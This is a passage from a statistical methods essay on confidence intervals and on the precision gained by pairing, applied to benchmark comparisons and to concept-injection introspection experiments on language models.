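Real scores may not resemble the normal and exponential populations that are convenient for theory, so André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, built their simulated populations from benchmark results. One part of the study used the scores of 19 models on 12 tasks that involve outlining organs or tumours in scans. Textbook distributions fitted almost none of these scores. The researchers fitted a flexible curve to each set, treated it as the true population and drew 10,000 samples from it at each of several sizes.

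One of their measures was the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a model's outline overlaps with the reference outline. With ten images, 95% t intervals for the average Dice score had a typical coverage of 92.5%. The percentile, BCa and "basic" bootstraps reached only 88% to 89%. (The basic bootstrap is the mirror image of the percentile interval, and both this study and Hesterberg's found it generally the least reliable.)

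The t interval had better coverage because it was wider. BCa sometimes matched it with 25 images and consistently did with 50, when the percentile interval also came close. Coverage improved more slowly for skewed measures. The percentile interval typically needed about 25 images to reach 92.5% coverage for Dice, but about 75 for a measure based on the distance between outlines. Skewness accounted for roughly half of the variation in how quickly coverage improved.

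André and colleagues conclude that the percentile bootstrap is the most robust choice across settings. Those settings include medians, measures of spread and classification scores, for which the t interval is often unavailable. For the average of ten scores, the t interval was still the best of the methods they compared, which is consistent with Hesterberg's warning about small samples. BCa failed badly for medians, and its coverage got worse as the sample grew.

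These simulations concern the scores of one model at a time, and differences between two conditions could be more or less symmetric than those scores. The results are still reasonable grounds for caution in studies with few concepts, because even the t interval's coverage fell below 95% with ten realistic scores.

### Simulations of yes-or-no answers

Bowyer and colleagues, who oppose normal-theory intervals for small benchmarks, ran the simulations that come closest to a paired comparison of language models. They chose 100 settings of the models' true abilities and, for each setting, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Every answer was either right or wrong.

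In the paired version, each setting had a true accuracy for model A, another for model B, and a correlation. The simulation drew each accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correlation was usually positive, averaging one third. For each question, the simulation drew two normal numbers with that correlation, one per model, and marked a model's answer correct if its number was above zero. The means of the two numbers were set to give each model its true accuracy.

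When there were few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tested in this setting, including the paired normal interval and the bootstrap, covered the true difference far too rarely. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% normal interval for a single model's accuracy covered the true value only 92.5% of the time.

One cause is that right-or-wrong answers can show no variation in the sample. If two models get the same nine of ten questions right, every paired difference is zero, and so is the standard error. The normal and bootstrap intervals then contain only zero, even though ten questions are too few to show that the models are equal.

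#### Their Bayesian alternative

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian credible intervals, which start from a stated view of which accuracies are plausible and update it with the data. For a paired comparison the calculation works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the starting distribution.
2. For each combination, calculate the probability that both models are right, that only A is, that only B is and that neither is.
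3. Weight each combination by how probable it makes the observed counts of those four outcomes.
4. Redraw combinations in proportion to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy.

If the starting distribution is reasonable, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in the resulting interval, which is not true of a confidence interval. The same draws give the probability that one model is better than the other.

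The Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at every sample size, but the main test favoured them because it drew its accuracies and correlations from the same distribution that the Bayesian calculation used as its prior. When a simulation draws from the prior, credible intervals have the right coverage on average by construction.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated accuracies that came from different distributions, and the Bayesian interval's coverage approached its target at least as fast as that of the paired normal interval. They then fixed the models' true accuracies 0, 3 or 8 percentage points apart. The two methods had very similar coverage when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian advantage grew with the gap. The advantage is therefore smallest when there is little or no true difference, which is often the possibility that a study of small changes most needs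 to rule out.

#### The missing t multiplier

The paired normal interval in these simulations uses a multiplier of 1.96 at every sample size. Even on normal data, this would reduce coverage from the nominal 95% to 81% with three observations, 92% with ten and 94% with thirty. A t multiplier would fix this part of the problem.

Bowyer and colleagues report results for a t interval only for the case where the two models answer independently. It had better coverage, but they dismiss it because its width exceeded 1 in the smallest samples, arguing that an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the true value. That is true for one model's accuracy, but a difference between two accuracies can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so an interval would have to be 2 wide to be uninformative. Three right-or-wrong answers per model give very little information about a difference, so the interval should be very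 wide.

These results therefore apply most directly to studies with one yes-or-no trial per concept. A detection rate based on 1,000 trials can take many values, so eight concepts are unlikely to all show the same difference. For roughly normal effects, the standard Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives the same numbers as the t interval.

#### Whether to use the bootstrap at all

Miller considers the bootstrap usually unnecessary because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normal however the individual scores are distributed. The formula then gives the same interval as thousands of bootstrap resamples, with less computation.

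Bowyer and colleagues object to relying on that theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. The bootstrap did badly in the same simulations, so their objection doesn't support using it instead. The two papers would recommend much the same interval for a benchmark of several thousand questions, and neither would recommend the percentile bootstrap for a small one.

When a study has only a few concepts and measures a detection rate for each, the t interval is the best default. Its main weakness is that it handles skewed effects poorly, but readers can check for skew if the study lists every concept's effect. When each concept has a single yes-or-no outcome, the paired Bayesian interval and the exact McNemar test are better choices. The bootstrap is most useful for statistics with no simple formula, such as a median effect, and works best with at least several dozen concepts.

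### When researchers choose the concepts

All these simulations draw their data at random from the population that the interval is meant to describe, so their coverage figures do not apply to hand-picked concepts. No simulation of this kind can estimate the coverage for those concepts, because nobody knows how they differ from the rest of the population.

The sign-flip test can partly avoid the problem if it tests a narrow enough claim, such as that the condition makes no difference to any of these eight concepts. If that claim is true, bread's difference comes from trial noise alone and is as likely to be −4 as +4, however the researcher chose bread. A small p-value would be evidence that the condition affects at least one of the eight concepts, but it would not be evidence about any other concept.

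A biased list of concepts can make coverage arbitrarily low when the claim is about concepts in general. If B raises detection by an average of 3 points for concrete words and 0 for abstract ones, and the population contains equal numbers of each, the true average is 1.5 points. A researcher who draws only concrete words will get intervals centred, on average, on 3 points. If the effects vary as much as those in the invented table, a 95% t interval from eight such words covers the true average about 81% of the time. With 100 words, coverage falls to about 1%, because the interval is much narrower but still centred near 3 points.

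## How much pairing gains on measured benchmark scores

Most measurements of the gain from pairing come from benchmarks, many of which publish each model's result on every question. In these data, questions take the place of concepts, and models usually take the place of conditions. Pairing removes from almost none to more than 90% of the variance, depending on the comparison.

The analogy between benchmark questions and concepts is imperfect. Most benchmark answers are scored right or wrong, while a detection rate can take many values. The same questions also tend to be hard for different language models, which Wang attributes to the models' similar training data and methods. The same concepts may not be hard for two layers of one model, or for two ways of steering it. The overlap in which items are hard could be greater than between two separate models, because the layers or methods share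 a network, or smaller, if a steering vector that works at one layer has no effect at another.

### Comparing every pair of models

Wang's all-pairs method runs the paired analysis on every pair of models that took a benchmark. When there are several answers per question, he also separates trial noise from concept noise. His data include single answers to the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, and about 1,000 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH500, a mathematics test.

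Wang's rule for an unpublished correlation comes from these measurements, in which the paired variance was close to the variance of one model's score, p(1 − p) for a model with accuracy p. An unpaired comparison of two equally accurate models has twice that variance, so pairing roughly halved the variance. For models that solve half of SWE-bench Verified, a lead has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant with pairing and 6.2 without.

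Wang's explanation starts from u, a model's chance of answering a given question correctly. He finds that u approximately follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts many questions near 0 or 1. When p is 0.5, about two questions in five have a chance below 10% or above 90%. The trial variance of a question is u(1 − u), and under this distribution its average is

E[u(1 − u)] = p(1 − p)/2

A model's variance is therefore half trial noise and half concept noise. If two models are equally likely to answer each question correctly, subtracting their scores removes all the concept noise and leaves the trial noise of both, which adds up to p(1 − p).

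This explanation is incomplete. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, concept noise exceeded trial noise at a temperature of 0.2, so the models' chances of answering individual questions correctly must have differed. The total noise still matched the prediction. At a temperature of 0.8, trial noise was larger than concept noise, but the total was much the same. This supports Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can turn trial noise into differences between questions. The rule is better treated as a pattern in existing benchmark data than as a guarantee of the theory.

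The rule describes models of similar ability, because Wang plots only pairs whose scores are within five standard errors of each other. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance are mostly guessing, and the measured noise is closer to what independent answers would give. No single figure holds for every pair, because two nearly identical models will differ from each other much less than either differs from a third.

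### The HumanEval thresholds

The same arithmetic accounts for most of Wang's significance thresholds for HumanEval, where each model solves about half of the 164 problems. Each model's variance is 0.25, of which 0.125 is trial noise and 0.125 is concept noise under the Beta distribution.

| Analysis | Noise that remains | Variance per question | Standard error (points) | Significant gap (points) |
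|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | both kinds, from both models | 0.50 | 5.5 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | concept noise of both models | 0.25 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | trial noise of both models | 0.25 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | real differences between the models' chances | about 0.02 to 0.07 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing alone and averaging alone reach the same threshold because each removes half of the variance. In the last row, the Beta model would predict a standard error of zero if both models had identical chances on every problem. Wang's figure of 1 to 2 points reflects how much the hard problems differ from one real model to another. Multiplying that figure by √164 gives a standard deviation of 13 to 26 points for the difference between two models' chances on one problem.

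The two rows with averaged answers are the most relevant to studies of detection rates, because a rate based on hundreds of trials has little trial noise left. In those rows, pairing cuts the variance on HumanEval to between a quarter and a fifteenth of its unpaired value, compared with about half for single answers. The models' true rates would then have a correlation of about 0.74 to 0.93, which is high but well below the 0.995 in the invented table of eight concepts.

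After scores are paired, most of the remaining variance usually comes from trial noise. On MATH500, the standard error from trial noise is typically at least twice that from concept noise, so trial noise accounts for at least four fifths of the paired variance. Wang finds the same tendency across benchmarks at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Averaging over repeated trials helps so much after pairing because it reduces this larger source of noise.

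### Two training runs from one checkpoint

Pairing helps even more when the models are closely related. Wang compares two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint. B scored above A on SWE-bench Verified throughout training, but an unpaired bootstrap put A ahead on many of the redrawn sets of 500 problems.

A paired bootstrap gave a z-score of 1.7, meaning the difference was 1.7 times its standard error, and a p-value of about 0.09. When Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score rose to 3.5 and the p-value fell to about 0.0005.

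These numbers fit his estimate that the standard error from concept noise was about a sixth of that from trial noise. Dividing the trial variance by five would shrink the total standard error to 47% of its original size, which would raise a z-score from 1.7 to 3.6. If the chances on each problem follow the Beta distribution, the two runs' true rates have a correlation of about 0.97.

The gap between the two training curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because every point on both curves is measured on the same 500 problems. Wang gives a hypothetical case in which both models can answer only the test questions that leaked into their training data. If slightly more questions leak into B's training data by chance, B's curve stays higher even though B is no better at anything else.

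The paired standard error accounts for the random choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs of the same method. Wang also compared models that differed only in their random training seed. These pairs produced significant differences more often than the nominal rate on the question-answering benchmark NQ, and less often on HellaSwag. A z-score of 3.5 is therefore good evidence that the two trained models differ, but weaker evidence that one training method is better. Researchers who compute only one set of steering vectors for each method have a similar problem.

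Pairing and averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 true-or-false questions and model B has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to detect B's 1-point lead. With enough answers per question, that lead becomes statistically significant. Yet a majority vote over many answers would bring both models to 100%, so Wang concludes that researchers need a separate standard for how large a difference matters.

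### Clean and altered images

An experiment with and without an intervention keeps the model the same and changes something else. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide such data in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*. They tested 44 image classifiers on photographs and on altered versions of the same photographs. The digital alterations were nine types of corruption, each at two strengths. The physical alterations were new photographs of the image, taken either on a screen under 54 conditions or in print under 162 conditions.

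A classifier gives the same output every time it is run on the same image, so repeated trials would add no information. The paired differences vary only because the alteration affects the output differently from image to image.

The table gives the variance of the paired difference divided by the sum of the two separate variances, averaged over classifiers and conditions. Wei and colleagues call a physical condition mild if the classifiers' average accuracy is at least 40%, severe if it is between 20% and 40%, and extreme if it is below 20%.

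| Alteration | Variance ratio, right-or-wrong score | Reduction in interval width | Variance ratio, probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.32 | 43% | 0.20 |
| Screen, mild | 0.47 | 31% | 0.34 |
| Screen, severe | 0.87 | 7% | 0.82 |
| Screen, extreme | 0.95 | 3% | 0.93 |
| Print, mild | 0.71 | 16% | 0.61 |
| Print, severe | 0.85 | 8% | 0.80 |
| Print, extreme | 0.98 | 1% | 0.98 |

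Across all conditions, the ratio for right-or-wrong scores is 0.55 for screens and 0.87 for prints. Some of this gap comes from the mix of conditions, because more than half of the print results are extreme, compared with fewer than a tenth of the screen results. If the prints had the same mix as the screens, their ratio would average about 0.75.

The gain nearly vanishes in extreme conditions because almost every altered image scores zero, so the scores vary too little to have much covariance with the scores on the originals. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of the original images right and 5% of the altered ones, and it gets the original right whenever it gets the altered version right. The variances are 0.160 and 0.0475, and the covariance is 0.05 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.01. Pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.2075 to 0.1875, a ratio of 0.90, even though the overlap is as large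 as it can be. If accuracy on the altered images were 70%, the largest possible overlap would give a ratio of 0.24.

Pairing would add little precision in a steering experiment if the model detected almost no concepts at one of the two layers. This would rarely matter, because a drop from 80% to 5% is obvious without a narrow interval. Precision matters more for small changes, and the two layers' scores can also be more strongly correlated when the change is small.

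Pairing helped more when the score was the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label than when it was simply right or wrong. A right-or-wrong score turns a small shift in that probability into either no change or a complete reversal. Detection rates can also take intermediate values, so they may benefit more from pairing than single yes-or-no outcomes do, but results from image classifiers are only indirect evidence for this.

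### Measuring and reporting the gain

Pairing tends to help more when the conditions being compared are more similar. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) estimates the same models' improvements with different judges, who score identical responses on a ten-point scale. The paired standard error of the difference between two judges was typically 0.451 times what independent estimates would give, so the variance ratio was about 0.20. This figure is the median of 1,152 comparisons that share data, so they are not separate confirmations. The standard errors in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) give a ratio of 0.50 for the language model Yi-6B and its chat version, but 0.74 for two models from different developers.

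Still, a description of two conditions isn't enough to predict the gain. Mild screen and mild print conditions sound alike, but their ratios are 0.47 and 0.71. In the study by Wei and colleagues, the ratio for screen images ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 across groups of classifiers.

Two published averages aren't enough to calculate the gain either. If accuracy is 80% under one condition and 70% under the other, the share of items that are right under both could be from 50% to 70%. The variance ratio would be 1.32 at 50%, where pairing widens the interval, and 0.24 at 70%. For the digital alterations, the possible range for the share right under both, given the overall accuracies, averaged 23 percentage points. Only about 14% of the images changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

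For right-or-wrong scores, researchers can settle the matter by publishing one more number, the count of items that were right under both conditions.

### Samples of ten or fifty concepts

The ratios from these benchmarks are based on at least 164 items, and usually on 500 or more. A correlation measured on only ten concepts could be far from the true value. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the scores are roughly normal, 95% of samples of ten concepts will have a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.86. With equal variances, the apparent variance ratio would then be between 0.14 and 1.2. With fifty concepts, the correlation would be between about 0.26 and 0.68, and the ratio between 0.32 and 0.74. A large gain from pairing in one small study is therefore weak evidence that the next study will find a large gain too.

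Measuring concept noise alone is even harder, because researchers must subtract the trial noise from the observed effects. When Wang drew only five answers per question from MATH500 and skipped this correction, his estimate of the paired concept noise was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. In tests on simulated and real data, his corrected variance estimates had typical errors of up to 25% with 100 questions and 13% with 400. He relies on the normal approximation only above about 100 questions.

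None of these benchmarks shows how skewed the effects of steering or probing are across concepts. Benchmark ratios can help with rough planning, but researchers with ten concepts should compute the interval from their own ten differences.

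## Concept-injection experiments over hundreds of concepts

In concept-injection experiments, researchers add a steering vector to a model and ask the model whether it notices. These experiments measure concepts directly instead of using benchmark questions as a stand-in. One experiment ran 100 trials on each of 500 concepts, enough to show how widely results differ between concepts and how precisely researchers can estimate the average across them.

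### From 50 concepts to 500

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the design and tried it on Anthropic's Claude models. It has five steps:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread."
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about 100 other words. What remains is the steering vector for bread.
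3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Add the steering vector to the activations, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
5. Run control trials with the same prompt and no injection.

A second language model then grades the answers. The control trials matter because a model that always claimed to notice something would have a perfect detection rate.

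Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, so an exact 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0% to 3.6%. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), which describes training a small model to detect injections, likewise reports an interval of 0% to 6% for no false positives in 60 trials.

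For each combination of model, layer and strength, Lindsey ran 50 trials, each with a word drawn at random from the list. Because each trial has its own draw, it is reasonable to use the number of trials as the sample size. If ten of the 50 succeeded, the exact interval for the average success rate over the list is 10% to 34%. But the trials for two layers need not use the same words, so a comparison between the layers isn't paired.

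Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, applied the method to Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They kept Lindsey's 50 words and added 450 more from 20 categories. Their detection rate counts any coherent claim to have noticed an injected thought, whether or not the model names the right concept. They ran 100 trials per concept, with ten answers to each of ten prompts that differed only in their trial number, from "Trial 1" to "Trial 10".

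The control trials used ten prompts, numbered 1 to 10, and produced no false positives. Some higher trial numbers did produce them, and "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples. Trials with the same number form a cluster, and thousands more control trials numbered 1 to 10 would not have revealed the problem with "Trial 30".

### How much the concepts differ

The average detection rate was 38.2% and the median was 30.0%. The rate was exactly 0% for 63 concepts, including silk, mirrors and irony, and at least 90% for 55 concepts, including garlic (100%) and trees (97%).

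Macar and colleagues do not state the standard deviation across concepts, but it can be estimated from their average, which they list as 38.2 ± 1.5 without defining the 1.5. If 1.5 is the standard error across 500 concepts, the standard deviation is 1.5 × √500, or about 33.5 points. The 1.5 can't be half the width of a 95% interval, because the standard deviation would then be only 17, and the 63 concepts at zero and the 55 at 90% or more would push it to at least 22 even if every other concept sat exactly at the average. Standard deviations from 32.4 to 34.7 would all give a standard error that rounds to 1.5, and the calculations below use 33.

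| Data | Unit of analysis | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around 38.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 concepts | concept | 4.7 | 28.8 to 47.6 |
| 500 concepts | concept | 1.5 | 35.3 to 41.1 |
| 50,000 pooled trials | trial | 0.2 | 37.8 to 38.6 |

The last row wrongly treats all 50,000 answers as independent. If used to estimate the average for concepts in general, its interval would contain the true average about 23% of the time instead of 95%.

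Even the concept may be too small a unit of analysis for some claims. Macar and colleagues built most of their list from categories, and words in the same category may resemble each other. Suppose that differences between categories made up a tenth of the variance, an invented share, and that the 20 categories of 25 words each were a sample from many more. The standard error would then be 2.7 points instead of 1.5, because 500 related words can give a less precise estimate than 500 independent ones.

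The mix of concepts on the list also affects comparisons between models. Gemma tended to detect concrete, distinctive things and often missed abstract ones such as karma and skepticism. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as justice and betrayal, although Lindsey's stricter score also required the model to name the concept correctly. Even if researchers tested both models on the same words, a higher share of abstract words would shift the average difference towards Opus.

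### Two interventions on the same concepts

The 500 concepts are most useful for comparing Gemma with an altered version. Each concept has the same steering vector, prompt, injection layer and injection strength in both models, so none of these can explain a change in its score.

#### Removing one layer's contribution

Every layer of the model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes the activations at each position in the text separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with the average output that MLP produces without an injection. If the model needs that MLP to detect injections, detection should fall. Detection fell most at layer 45, where the average dropped 14.8 points, from 39.0% to 24.2%.

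The researchers estimated these rates without generating full answers. They multiplied the model's probability for each possible first word by how often answers starting with that word had counted as detections in the earlier trials, then added up the products. This removes the noise from sampling new answers, but it assumes that a given first word leads to a detection just as often after the MLP is removed. If that assumption is wrong, the rates for all 500 concepts could be off in the same direction, and no confidence interval across concepts would show the error.

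The researchers plot 95% intervals across the 500 concepts around the detection rates, but they do not state whether they computed intervals on the per-concept differences. For a fall this large, that matters little. To see when it would matter, suppose that removing the MLP multiplied every concept's rate by 0.62, which gives the observed averages. Concepts at 0% would not change, concepts at 100% would lose 38 points, and the effects would have a standard deviation of 12.5 points.

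| Concepts | Unpaired 95% interval (points) | Paired 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −44.2 to 14.7 | −25.3 to −4.3 |
| 50 | −25.7 to −3.9 | −18.4 to −11.2 |
| 500 | −18.2 to −11.4 | −15.9 to −13.7 |

Both analyses would show a clear fall with 500 concepts, but only the paired one would with eight. The real gain from pairing is probably smaller than this, because the MLP is unlikely to matter in exactly the same proportion for every concept.

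#### Training a bias vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a bias vector, a fixed vector added to the activations whichever concept they inject. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model report injections correctly and deny them on control trials. When they tested it on the other 100 concepts, adding the vector at layer 29 raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false positives.

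Training and test trials had to use different concepts. If trials on garlic had appeared in both sets, the vector could have helped the model recognise garlic in particular. Testing on held-out concepts rules out that explanation, and comparing each concept with and without the vector keeps the test paired.

The paper gives the gain of 74.7 points without a confidence interval, but the limits of a percentage allow a conservative estimate of one. No concept can gain or lose more than 100 points, so effects that average 74.7 can have a standard deviation of at most about 67. With 100 concepts, that maximum gives an interval from about 61 to 88, so the gain is far too large to be due to chance in which concepts were held out.

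The baseline for the 74.7-point gain is less clear. It can't be the usual average of 38.2%, because the total would be more than 100%. The untreated model must therefore have detected at most 25.3% of the injections in this comparison. A random 100 of the 500 concepts would almost never average that low at the usual layer and strength, so the test probably used other settings.

An interval across concepts also leaves out variation between training runs. The result describes one trained vector, and a second run might produce a better or worse one. Testing on held-out concepts doesn't show how the vector performs on other tasks, either. In one such task, the researchers inserted a passage into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had written the passage. The bias vector lowered detection from 36.3% to 16.1%.

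*Training Introspective Behavior* also reports a gap of only 7.5 percentage points between the concepts used in training and new ones. The two sets contain different words, so the comparison can't be paired.

#### A change of 1.6 points

Pairing matters more for the smaller contrasts in the study by Macar and colleagues. They trained another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Standard DPO compares the model during training with a frozen copy of itself. The detection rate exceeded the false positive rate by 14.4 ± 1.6 points with the copy and by 12.8 ± 2.1 points without it.

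If the ± figures are standard errors, as the one for Gemma appears to be, the unpaired standard error of the 1.6-point difference is 2.6. The difference would be significant only if the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.94 or higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the model can still tell injections from controls without the frozen copy, and the 12.8-point result supports that. Testing whether the copy adds anything requires the per-concept differences.

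### Sorting concepts by their scores

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues divided the 500 concepts by detection rate, calling the 242 at 32% or above successes and the other 258 failures. They tested whether a single direction in the activations explains why the model detects some concepts and misses others.

The direction runs from the average failure vector to the average success vector. Any steering vector is the sum of a part along this direction and a remainder. The researchers replaced the part along the direction in each concept's vector with the corresponding part from a random concept in the opposite group, and then did the same with the remainder.

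| Group | Before (%) | Direction swapped (%) | Remainder swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 66.1 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| Failures | 8.8 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

Both groups moved towards the middle, which is a reason to suspect regression to the mean. Items selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. A concept is more likely to land in the success group if it was lucky in the trials used for sorting, and that luck does not repeat. High scorers then fall and low scorers rise even without an intervention.

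The size of this effect depends on how much of the spread in scores is trial noise. The expected movement of a group is approximately

movement = (share of variance from trial noise) × (group average − overall average)

A single yes-or-no answer with an average of 38.2% has a variance of 38.2 × 61.8, about 2,361. With the standard deviation of 33 assumed above, about 1,076 of this comes from real differences between concepts and 1,285 from trial noise. Averaging 100 trials cuts the trial noise to about 13, which is 1.2% of the variance in the per-concept averages. The successes averaged 27.9 points above the overall mean and the failures 29.4 below it, so regression to the mean would move each group by about a third of a point. Swapping the direction moved them by 27.1 and 25.4 points.

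If trial noise is this large, concept scores from two separate sets of ten trials should have a correlation of about 0.89. Macar and colleagues report that the ranking of concepts was stable across trial numbers, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, which supports the noise estimate.

Regression to the mean would have been a serious problem with fewer trials. With ten trials per concept, it would move each group's average by about 3 points. With one trial, every concept that succeeded would start at 100% and every concept that failed at 0%. On a second trial, the first group would average about 66% and the second about 21%. A researcher who had made an ineffective change between the two trials might conclude that the change caused both shifts.

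Regression to the mean may have contributed even less than a third of a point. The starting rates have a weighted average of 36.5%, but it would be 38.2% if they came from the same trials that sorted the 500 concepts. The researchers may have measured the starting rates in new trials, in which case the regression had already happened before the swap, or they may have used only some of the concepts. A study can avoid this problem by sorting concepts on half of the trials and taking the starting rates from the other half.

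A simpler explanation for the movement towards the middle is that each swap gives a concept part of a vector from the opposite group. The two groups started 57.3 points apart. Swapping the direction lowered detection among successes by 47% of that gap and raised it among failures by 44%, while swapping the remainder moved them by 38% and 42%. This is good evidence that the direction alone does not determine detection. General damage from the swap can't explain the whole pattern, because it would be unlikely to raise detection among the failures. It could account for part of the fall among the successes, and swapping parts between two successes would measure how much.

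Lindsey's 20% may be subject to a milder regression to the mean, because it comes from the best of many layers and strengths. Each setting had only 50 trials, so the best one probably scored slightly above its true rate. The excess seems to have been small, since a variant of the prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials.

### Nine hand-picked concepts

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested nine concepts on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They used a steering vector to inject a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. They directly read the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of sampling answers. When the prompt included a document arguing that such introspection is possible, the probability averaged 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

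They then asked the model to choose the injected concept from a list of the nine. The table gives the probability of the right choice, read from a late layer of the model, and the average probability of that same choice across all nine injections. The average shows the model's bias toward that answer regardless of which concept they inject.

| Concept | Chosen when injected (%) | Chosen on average (%) | Difference (points) |
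|---|---|---|---|
| programming | 99.7 | 43.0 | +56.7 |
| truth | 95.6 | 32.1 | +63.6 |
| love | 38.9 | 4.8 | +34.0 |
| music | 11.8 | 6.3 | +5.5 |
| fear | 10.2 | 1.6 | +8.6 |
| death | 5.9 | 10.7 | −4.8 |
| creativity | 4.2 | 1.2 | +3.0 |
| cats | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| bread | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 29.7 | 11.1 | +18.5 |

Almost none of these concepts score near the average of 29.7%. Without programming and truth, the average would be 10.2%, slightly below the 11.1% expected from guessing. The standard deviation is 40 points and the standard error 13, so a t interval for the average over concepts in general runs from −1% to 61%. The lower end is impossible, which suggests that nine scores this uneven are too few for a t interval.

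Subtracting the average choice rate matters because models can have favourite answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often detect an injection but cannot identify it, and then guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A high score for a favourite word may partly reflect such guesses. Qwen's favourites were programming and truth, and both remain well above their average rates after the subtraction.

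The differences in the last column are paired, but even with pairing, nine concepts are too few for a precise estimate. The average difference is 18.5 points, with a t interval from −1.5 to 38.6. The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 20/512, or 0.039, which is significant at the 5% level, although the t interval includes zero. Neither result is very reliable, because the effects are skewed and the nine answers share the same 100% of probability. The model clearly carries some information about which of these nine concepts the researchers injected, but we know almost nothing about how well it would do on a tenth.

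Training ten versions of each steering vector from different random seeds doesn't increase the number of concepts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues plot the standard deviation over all 90 combinations of seed and concept, which fairly describes the spread. But a reader who divided a standard deviation of 40 points by √90 would be counting ten vectors for bread as ten concepts, and would get a standard error of 4.2 points instead of the 13 that comes from dividing by √9. They acknowledge that nine hand-picked concepts are not a systematic sample.

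The scores also depend heavily on the prompt, and the effect differs by concept. With a more poetic question and a document about human introspection, the rate of correct identification rose from 5.9% to 89% for death but fell from 95.6% to 86% for truth. It stayed above 99% for programming, and the model still never identified bread, which Gemma had detected in 91% of trials.

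## Experiments comparing steering and probing methods across concepts

Researchers usually rank steering and probing methods by their average scores over many concepts. The difference between two averages is a paired comparison only if both methods were tested on the same concepts, and a dispute over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends partly on whether they were. An SAE is a network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Many features respond to a recognisable topic, so researchers label them and use them as probes or steering vectors.

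### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods for detecting concepts in text and about a dozen for steering a model towards them. They used two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they sampled 500 concepts from published lists of SAE labels. Many of the concepts are phrases, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations".

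For detection, each method scored how strongly the concept was present in each passage. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept, at 14 strengths for the methods with an adjustable strength. A second language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and method, and computed the final score on the other five, so that a strength that did well by chance on the first five would not inflate it.

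| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Win rate against SAEs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0 |

Prompting simply tells the model to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of finetuning that train a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method out-steered the SAE, with a tie counting as half a win. (The text of the paper gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference in means, but the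 four rates in its own table average 81.8% and 58.7%.)

#### Which comparisons are paired

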